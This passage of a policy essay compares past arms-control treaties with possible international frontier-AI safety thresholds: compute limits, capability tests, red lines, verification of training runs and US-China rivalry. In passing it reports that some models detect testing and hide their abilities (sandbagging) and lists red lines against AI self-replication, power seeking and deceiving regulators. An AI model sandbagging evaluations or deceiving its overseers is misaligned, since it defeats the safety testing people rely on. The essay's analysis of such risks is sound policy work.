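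A complete ban on nuclear tests has proved harder. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The treaty's monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

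Very small tests show why those inspections matter. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, said two disputed events were too small for anyone to establish their cause from the monitoring data alone. A limit of zero is clear, but it is harder to verify than 150 kilotons, and 44 governments, rather than two, have the power to hold up this treaty.

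### Biological weapons: a ban by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is firmer than any AI principle. Each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, sets no numerical limit on how much of any agent a country may hold and provides for no inspectors.

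Suppose a laboratory holds a kilogram of anthrax bacteria and says it is testing vaccines. An outsider would have to know what the staff intended to tell whether the laboratory was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. A limit on quantity would be clearer but might not help much, since a laboratory can grow a small legal stock into a large illegal one within days.

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons partly by leaving chemical weapons out of the treaty. Britain proposed this in 1969, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban both. Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter attacks and would not give them up without assurance that others were doing the same. President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons that November. In 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone, and the General Assembly endorsed it by 110 votes to 0. France abstained, partly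 because it doubted that the international controls were adequate, and China called the convention a "sham".

France's doubts were justified. Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors after 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

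The Soviet Union had helped write the treaty and was one of the three governments that kept its official records, so other governments could learn almost nothing about its plans from its signature. It had gained credit for disarmament and given up very little, as the costless-reputation explanation would predict. It may also have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States, which had endorsed the same sentence, did the opposite and destroyed its own stocks.

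A party that suspects a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. No party did so until 2022, when Russia accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. Only two of the council's 15 members voted for an investigation.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a means of verification. Experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and from 1995 a group open to all parties negotiated a binding text. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of drug companies and its own defence research. The convention now has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, but it still has no inspections after more than fifty years.

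The same convention also contained a vague promise that did lead to numerical limits. In Article IX, the parties agreed to negotiate "in good faith" towards a ban on chemical weapons. The ban they completed 21 years later provided for inspectors and set exact quantities, including a limit of one tonne on each country's total holdings of the most dangerous chemicals. Numbers suited chemical weapons better than biological ones because chemical stocks do not grow by themselves and companies already kept records of the ingredients.

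### Cyberattacks: eleven norms and an argument about law

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The norms listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) include not intentionally damaging another state's critical infrastructure and not harming its emergency response teams for cyberattacks. CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report* describes both rules as a success for American negotiators.

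The norm on infrastructure has a large gap. It applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers an attack lawful can say the norm does not cover it. Governments also decide for themselves which infrastructure counts as critical. The norm on emergency response teams is much narrower and has no such condition, but governments still need to find out who carried out an attack before they can apply the norm.

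In December 2015, the General Assembly agreed by consensus to be guided by the report, according to the United Nations' *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*. That month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied responsibility.

The next group of experts tried to be more specific but failed to reach agreement in June 2017. The 2015 report had mentioned states' "inherent right" to take measures recognised in the UN Charter, but did not use the words "self-defence". It had also listed principles from the laws of war, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, but qualified them with "where applicable" and did not name that body of law. In 2017 Western governments wanted to state explicitly that self-defence and the laws of war applied to cyberattacks.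 Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield and justify military retaliation. Russia and China reportedly also opposed the wording.

This is one of the clearest examples of hidden disagreement coming into the open. Governments had accepted the phrases two years earlier, and the consensus broke when some of them asked for the usual legal terms. A sudden change in the political climate does not explain the failure very well, because relations between Russia and the West had been bad since 2014, before the successful report.

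After 2017 the United States and Russia each sponsored a new UN group, and both groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021. In July 2025 governments agreed by consensus to create a permanent UN body on the subject, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls a major outcome of four years' work. The body held its first full session in July 2026.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes how the body has inherited the split between states that want to implement the existing norms and states that want new binding ones. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block them. States objected to 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, and did not have to give reasons. Delegates have begun to argue about whether "informal" working groups may invite experts excluded from the main meeting, because nobody defined "informal".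 The first of those groups are due to meet on 7 December 2026.

At the July session of the UN Global Mechanism, Russia's delegation stressed the need for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. Four months later, Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons. It might expect to gain more from a cyber treaty than from one on autonomous weapons, or to evade it more easily, because an attacker can often hide behind criminals or route an attack through another country. A government's support for binding rules is therefore weak evidence of restraint when others can't easily check whether it keeps them.

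### What distinguishes the two numerical treaties

| Case | Can the limited thing be measured? | Verification | Cost of compliance | Parties needed | Did a vague text come first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, tonnes of a few chemicals | Governments' own reports, with atmospheric measurements as a check | Fairly low once substitutes existed | The main producers and consumers | Yes, by two and a half years | Binding cuts, then a phase-out |
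| Climate | Emissions yes, fair shares no | Mostly governments' own reports | High, across the whole economy | At least the largest emitters | Yes, by 18 years | Shared temperature goal, self-chosen targets |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, but with a wide margin of error | Seismic at first, later on site | Moderate | Two | A pledge to end all tests, 11 years earlier | 150 kilotons, in force after 16 years |
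| Biological weapons | Not well, because purpose decides | None | Low for governments that did not want the weapons | Every country able to make them | Yes, the 1972 ban itself | No quantities or inspections |
| Cyberattacks | The damage often yes, the attacker often no | None | Loss of tools for sabotage | Dozens of states | Yes, the 2015 norms | Voluntary norms and a permanent forum |

Negotiators succeeded in setting numerical limits when they could measure what they wanted to limit, when countries could comply without giving up too much, and when a fairly small group of countries mattered most. A limit on training computation would resemble the 1974 treaty in two of these ways, because developers can count operations and most frontier developers are in two countries. But countries would probably have to give up far more, because frontier models are becoming more valuable, while very large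 bombs were becoming less so. Whether anyone could verify the limit is a separate problem.

The pattern is only suggestive, because five cases are too few to show which of at least five possible causes mattered most, and the two successes share several of them. The comparison also favors well-known agreements. People remember the Vienna Convention because of what followed it, and a 1985 convention that led to nothing would be unlikely to appear here. The sample therefore probably makes vague texts look more productive than they usually are.

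### Does a vague text have to come first?

The 1974 threshold test ban counts against this claim. The two sides went from agreeing in principle on an unspecified limit to signing a treaty with a number in under four months. There is reason to doubt that their 1963 pledge to end all tests prepared the way. The two governments had already been negotiating a complete ban since 1958, and verification had held them up. In 1974 the Americans also preferred a threshold to the complete ban they had pledged to seek.

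The naval powers that negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty agreed on numbers without first agreeing on a general principle. When the conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by naming individual warships that each leading naval power should scrap. The powers signed a treaty with exact tonnages less than three months later.

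The more modest claim that vague texts help is harder to reject. The Vienna Convention committed governments to joint research and further talks, and gave them a legal framework to which they could add a protocol. That may have saved a year or more once the scientific evidence grew stronger. But the governments that wanted numerical limits had wanted them before the convention, and the ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes seem to have changed more minds than the convention's phrase "appropriate measures" did.

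Delay in setting numbers can also do harm. The climate convention gave governments a reason to meet every year, but emissions rose for most of the years they spent discussing what "dangerous" meant. The Biological Weapons Convention may even have reduced the pressure for verification, because governments could say they had already banned the weapons. Supporters of an AI threshold might therefore do better to propose a number early, even if others reject it, than to wait for the principles to become more specific.

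### Do opposed values prevent numerical limits?

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion, elections and who should govern much of the world, but they agreed on a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. Neither had to accept the other's reasons, as Sunstein's account of agreement on particulars would suggest. The Soviet Union also ratified the Montreal Protocol within two months of its entry into force. Canada shared most of its political values with the Europeans who stayed in the Kyoto Protocol, but it left when meeting its targets became expensive.

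Opposed values can still make a limit harder to put into effect. Americans were more willing to believe that a hostile communist government was cheating, and Soviet secrecy made that suspicion hard to dispel. This distrust and secrecy help explain why the treaty took 16 years to enter into force. The rivals had agreed on the number while they were still enemies but did not agree on thorough inspection until the Cold War was ending.

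Values matter more when governments disagree about what the danger is. Western governments in the cyber talks mainly want to protect computers and networks. Russia and China also want to protect the state from hostile information, and the code of conduct that they and four Central Asian governments proposed to the UN in 2015 reflects that broader aim. A number could not settle that disagreement, because one side may regard something as journalism that the other regards as an attack. Governments could mostly avoid this dispute by limiting training computation or a model's ability to help make a nerve agent, but not by limiting models that "threaten social stability".

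## What an agreement on frontier safety thresholds would require

Governments that wanted to limit frontier AI would first have to choose what to limit. Existing laws, company policies and scientists' proposals set limits on three different things: the computing power used to train a model, the dangerous tasks it can do, and behaviour that is unacceptable from any model. Computing power is the easiest for an outsider to measure but the least closely tied to harm.

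### Computing power

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer takes on extra duties once it has used 10^25 operations to train a model. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislators began with different definitions, but a March 2026 amendment aligned their RAISE Act with California's SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

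Even a count of operations needs definitions. California's count covers the main training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer might train a large model using 9 × 10^25 operations, have it write training data, and then train a smaller model on that data using another 2 × 10^25. The smaller model is far below the American threshold if inspectors count only its own training, but above it if they count both runs. An international agreement would have to settle such cases, and the developer would probably still count the operations from its own records.

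A fixed computing threshold goes out of date in two ways. As spending grows, it catches models that are no longer exceptional. In October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, but by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the EU's lower threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Better methods also let developers build dangerous models that stay below the threshold. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years they could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 1.25 × 10^25, well below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

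Developers that cross the American threshold mostly take on documentation and reporting duties. A large developer in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. For the smallest developer the California law fully covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. California legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

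CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest AI bills in American states failed, and that those that became law mostly copied what developers already did. By the standard of Downs et al., these laws are precise but shallow, and legislators had trouble passing anything deeper even though they didn't have to negotiate with a foreign rival. Critics cited in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* say that developers may also train models to just below the law's threshold.

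The US federal government has not published a numerical threshold for frontier safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump's order of June 2026 created a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. China could hardly adopt the same criteria if its officials are not allowed to read them.

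### Dangerous capabilities

A developer sets a capability threshold by naming something dangerous that a model might be able to do, testing for it, and promising to act if the model can do it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on such thresholds, and 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to define the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". By November 2025 at least 12 companies had a framework of this kind, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

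Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, since superseded, shows what these frameworks cover. It deals with models that could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, help with cyberattacks, or speed up AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels". The last of these is the hardest to define. A developer might find that AI agents let its researchers finish a year's work in six months, but whether that destabilises anything depends on what its competitors and their governments do next.

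Developers usually run the tests themselves. In the United States, a government centre, CAISI, has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from five developers before release. Testing is also becoming less reliable because some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour of this kind as a major practical challenge for safety testing. Inspections that count computing operations, rather than test the model, avoid this problem.

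Capability thresholds go out of date when models outgrow the tests. A few years ago, expert-level performance seemed like a distant warning line. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in biology and chemistry. Developers kept releasing models after that point, and argued about whether good answers on a test mean that an amateur could really make a weapon.

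When a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, and to stop if they are not good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three companies, found conditions for halting development in all three policies. OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" above a critical level of cyberattack ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the companies set their own thresholds and reserve the right to update their policies, and competition gives them a reason to loosen a threshold just as their models approach it.

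### Prohibited behaviour

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings that began in 2023. They proposed five red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
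- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence"
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

These are much more specific than "AI should be safe", but they still contain qualifiers such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". Several also concern what a system can do, so someone would have to test for them in advance, as with a capability threshold. If an agreement banned an action instead, inspectors could look for that action in a developer's logs. They might find that a model had copied itself to another server, but often only after it had happened.

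The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, and governments to register training runs above a certain size. Countries that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. This resembles the trade penalties in the Montreal Protocol, but an audit failure could shut American or Chinese companies out of each other's markets. Both governments have already restricted trade in AI for other reasons.

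A prohibition can become outdated when the practice it forbids becomes normal. In 2024, the idea of an AI system helping to build a better one still seemed unusual. Casper and colleagues report that developers now use AI to automate much of their internal safety and oversight work. If an engineer approves a plan that an AI system wrote, and other AI systems then carry it out, a developer can say that the work had human approval and assistance.

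The best-known campaign for red lines, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several leading Chinese scientists, as have organisations including Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with a treaty, national laws and an international body to check compliance. With less than four weeks left, governments have not done so.

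The campaign's organisers give examples of red lines but do not ask signatories to endorse any particular one. The campaign has the same weakness as the AI principles, because its supporters have agreed that there should be lines but not where to draw them. The organisers also cite UNESCO's clause on mass surveillance as a red line that governments have already accepted. China, Russia and Britain kept using the technology after that clause, so it is a poor precedent for a limit meant to change what governments do.

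Participants in the campaign's workshops repeatedly raised the same six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. This is some evidence that experts from different countries fear similar things. However, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one such meeting, states that its specific red lines did not have the full consensus of participants.

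### From "AI should be safe" to a rule on biological weapons

Biological weapons are probably the most promising subject for a shared threshold. The United States, China and Russia have all renounced them by treaty, and a contagious disease spread by terrorists would threaten all three. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (February 2026), from the American arms control organisation NTI and its Chinese counterpart CACDA, calls for technical guardrails on AI in biology and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It came out of unofficial talks, so it does not commit either government.

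Negotiators would have to answer at least seven questions to turn "AI should be safe" into a rule on frontier safety thresholds. The answers below are invented but plausible.

| Question | A possible answer | Where governments could disagree | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm does the rule cover? | Help with making biological weapons | Some may want to add content that threatens social stability | Values |
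| Whose misuse? | Anyone not working for a government | Each may suspect the other's military of using the model | Distrust |
| Which models must developers test? | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | A high line spares countries with less computing power | Interests |
| How much help is too much? | A 10-point rise in people's success rate | Strict limits delay profitable models, and experts disagree about the danger | Interests, and uncertainty about facts |
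| Who runs the test? | A national institute, with foreign observers | An institute could fake results, and observers could steal secrets | Distrust |
| What must the developer do? | Keep the model's weights private and add safeguards | Many Chinese developers publish their weights, while leading American ones mostly sell access | Interests |
| Who is exempt? | Approved vaccine laboratories | A laboratory could be a cover for a weapons programme | Distrust |

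An agreement might require a developer to let its national institute run the agreed biology trial before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If people using the model succeeded at the trial's tasks at least 10 percentage points more often than people using only the internet, the developer would have to keep the weights private and add safeguards until a repeat trial showed a smaller difference.

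Only one of the seven disagreements comes from differing values, and negotiators can avoid it by keeping the agreement's subject narrow. Nearly all the others come from conflicting interests or distrust, which vague principles do little to reduce.

The fourth question shows why a number would not end the argument. No institute can ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so the trial has to use harmless tasks, such as growing a safe virus, as a stand-in. Suppose 100 people try them with only the internet and 10 succeed, while 20 out of another 100 succeed with the model's help. The measured rise is 10 points, exactly at the limit. With groups of that size, though, the standard error is

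√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points, so the true rise could easily lie anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Seismologists faced the same difficulty with Soviet nuclear tests near 150 kilotons. If the institute recruited 1,000 people for each group, the range would shrink to about 7 to 13 points, but the trial would cost far more and would still leave room for dispute.

The phrase "only the internet" also causes a problem if the internet includes last year's AI models, because each new model then has to beat a higher baseline before it counts as dangerous. Five models in a row could each add 9 points and stay under the threshold, although together they had raised the success rate from 10% to 55%. Negotiators would have to fix the baseline in some past year. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* shows that New York's law instead covers models that could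 provide "expert-level assistance" with such weapons. This avoids the need for a baseline, but someone still has to decide what an expert would have said.

The sixth question may be the hardest. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them, and users can often remove the safeguards. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would therefore make sense for safety, but it would mainly restrict the Chinese developers who compete by giving their models away. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the US government wanted the rule for safety or for commercial advantage. They might accept it if developers could still publish weights that had passed safety tests, or if American developers accepted an equally burdensome duty.

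### What Chinese and Western documents have in common

China's most detailed official document on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes under the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0, from September 2025, is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it says much more than the first version about catastrophic risks, including terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of advanced systems. Version 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

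These dangers closely match those in Western frameworks. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy based on the EU's code of practice, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Some of the remedies match too. The Chinese drafters want developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of training data, and Casper and colleagues recommend shared filters for the same purpose. Agreeing to filter out this material would be an agreement on a particular measure in Sunstein's sense.

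The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote a framework that resembles the Western ones even more closely. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and if it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory used the framework to assess recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, and deception. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

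In February 2026 the laboratory published a new assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which covers five areas and no longer includes biology. Officials, however, were still paying attention to biology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and that TC260 had issued version 3.0 of its framework.

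Chinese and Western documents often share categories, but no numerical limit is known to appear in documents from both sides. Version 2.0 grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it, not by a count of operations. Even the EU and the American states, which do count operations, set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. In July 2026 Casper and colleagues still listed "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" in biology and chemistry among the subjects that need research. Their contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government think tank, all speaking for themselves, so the group would probably have known of a number that both sides accepted if there were one.

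The matching categories are not clear evidence of the Chinese government's intentions. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it wrote version 2.0 mainly for domestic readers, such as regulators and developers, and that its standards bodies were already working on rules to follow it. This counts against the view that China adopted language about catastrophic risks only to improve its reputation abroad. But they also note that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Chinese experts have also read the Western frameworks, so some of the similarity may come from borrowing rather than from an independent fear of the same events.

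Outsiders would find it hard to check how Chinese developers apply safety thresholds. The government think tank CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results don't name the models. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that a truly independent regulator could not work in China's one-party system, because powerful officials and the companies they support would not tolerate its criticism. China could also complain about American testing, which is voluntary and partly classified.

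### Checking a limit on training

A limit on training computation would be the easiest threshold to verify, because very large training runs are hard to hide completely. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about three months and use roughly as much electricity as a small city. According to figures from Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so inspectors in two countries could cover most of the relevant machines.

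Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing by looking at the building. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer give inspectors a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the recorded steps produce the snapshots. If a developer secretly used 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 100 chips at random would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000. This sampling would not detect chips in a data centre that the inspectors did not know about.

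More recent work combines several methods so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each had, for illustration, a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it about 98% of the time. A hidden data centre would defeat the three that need access to the chips, lowering the chance to about 88%. The paper stresses that many of the devices still have to be built or tested against attacks.

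The devices could also create new suspicion. American companies design most of the best chips, and Chinese officials have little reason to trust a monitoring feature that those companies install. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a product it sold there. Attached devices that both countries design and inspect would be easier to accept, but agreeing on them could still take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their test ban in 1974 but did not measure explosions at each other's test sites until 1988.

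Scientists at the dialogues have asked governments to prepare earlier. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice in 2024, they called for more funding for verification and imagined an international body that would eventually use verification to enforce national rules. At Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Asking for verifiable red lines is an advance on the Beijing statement, but inspectors cannot verify a ban on deception or power seeking by counting operations. They would have to examine how the finished model behaves, which means getting much closer to a developer's secrets.

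### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals could cooperate on research before agreeing to any limit, provided the work does not make the other side's models more capable. In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked whether joint work in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They found verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable. A protocol for reporting incidents, for instance, does not help anyone train a better model.

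Casper and colleagues cite that work and go further, saying that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone at "little to no competitive cost". That is too optimistic for some of the topics they discuss. They point out that companies hesitate to adopt AI agents because the agents are unreliable and insecure, so progress on these problems would help innovation as well as safety. A Chinese developer that learned from an American one how to make agents reliable would therefore gain a better product and a commercial advantage.

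Testing for biological risks poses a different problem, because a detailed test of what a model knows about weapons also shows a weapon-maker what they need to know. Governments could share a trial's design and overall score without sharing the questions. They could also cooperate on defences that have little to do with AI models, such as the DNA screening that NTI and CACDA want. If companies in both countries screened every DNA order for dangerous sequences, a model's harmful advice would be less useful to terrorists anywhere, and neither country's AI developers would have to slow down.

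The scientists' dialogue in London in April 2026 focused on such threats from outsiders. Its members called on states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. Governments may find it harder to cooperate on cyberattacks than on biological misuse, however, because they use cyberattacks against each other and few want to give them up.

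### Chips, models and "safety boundaries"

The Star reported that on the day the G20 agreed the Carolina Principles, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that he saw no reason to relax American controls on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Like those controls, a frontier safety threshold would restrict how much computing power developers can use, but the controls restrict only China's developers. A Chinese negotiator would naturally ask whether an American proposal to limit training was part of the same policy.

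In June 2026 the US government also briefly barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Star interpreted this as a sign that Washington did not want models capable of powerful cyberattacks to reach its adversaries. The ban also affected close European allies, so it was not aimed only at China. American officials apparently recognised a dangerous capability and responded by keeping it at home, which shows that fear of a dangerous model does not necessarily lead a government to seek a shared limit.

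Just before the G20 meeting, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, CCTV, was harsher, accusing the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI and criticising Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. Chinese developers would benefit from access to those models, but the charge is still hard to dismiss, because the company that warns most about dangerous models is in the same country as the government that restricts chip exports to keep its lead. A shared threshold would have to visibly bind American developers before many Chinese officials believed its purpose was safety.

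Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that China had also introduced AI export controls, but did not expect them to end the publication of Chinese models. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in the *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that tighter rules, a willingness to slow releases and a hard line on Nvidia imports make sense if Beijing expects a decade-long contest. On that reading, Beijing's willingness to slow releases is partly a way to compete.

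China and the United States are also building separate international groups. Tanner and colleagues report that by August 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai, and 24 had joined an American-led group on the supply of chips and minerals. A threshold negotiated in either group would leave out either China or the United States, the two countries that matter most.

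### Shared fear and relative advantage

Rival governments have a reason to agree on thresholds because some AI disasters would cross borders. A system that escaped human control, for example, would be no safer for the country that built it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese officials reportedly reacted with enthusiasm when the Beijing scientists presented their red lines, though the organisers' own side published that account, in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

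Some evidence also suggests that developers will restrain a model without an international agreement. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and in October it reported that the maker of Kimi, another Chinese model, had taken steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks. Such restraint is better evidence of a real interest in safety than signing a principle, but these decisions were made by companies, not governments.

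The case against agreement is that governments care about their position as well as their safety. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in a simple formula. The value *U* that a state places on an agreement is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its rival gains, and *k* is how much it minds the difference. Suppose a limit on training would be worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, because it slows the leader more. If *k* is 1, the American government values the agreement at 2 and should accept it. If *k* is 3, the value is −2 and it should refuse, although the agreement would make the country better off.

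Fear of catastrophe adds the same amount to *V* and *W*. If avoiding a disaster is worth another 3 to each country, *V* becomes 7 and *W* becomes 9. The gap is still 2, so with *k* at 3 the American value rises from −2 to 1, and the agreement becomes acceptable. Enough shared fear can outweigh any fixed concern about relative position. The two cases therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how likely each government thinks a disaster is and how much it minds the other catching up or pulling ahead.

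Washington currently seems to worry more about losing its lead in AI than about a catastrophe. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, treats Chinese AI itself as the danger and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. At Chapel Hill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised governments to regulate actual harm and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm", a category that includes any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. He sells the chips that a training limit would restrict, but Trump's dismissal of existential risk suggests that he is sympathetic to the argument. Beijing expresses more fear in its official documents, and Chinese companies also have less of a lead to lose.

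How much relative position matters also depends on the type of limit. A cap on the size of each training run would constrain the United States more, because it has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest machines. A freeze on total computing power would hurt China more, because it would lock in the American lead. A biology trial before release would delay developers in both countries by a few weeks and cost them some money, so neither government would gain much on the other, at least until a model failed the trial and its developer had to keep the weights private.
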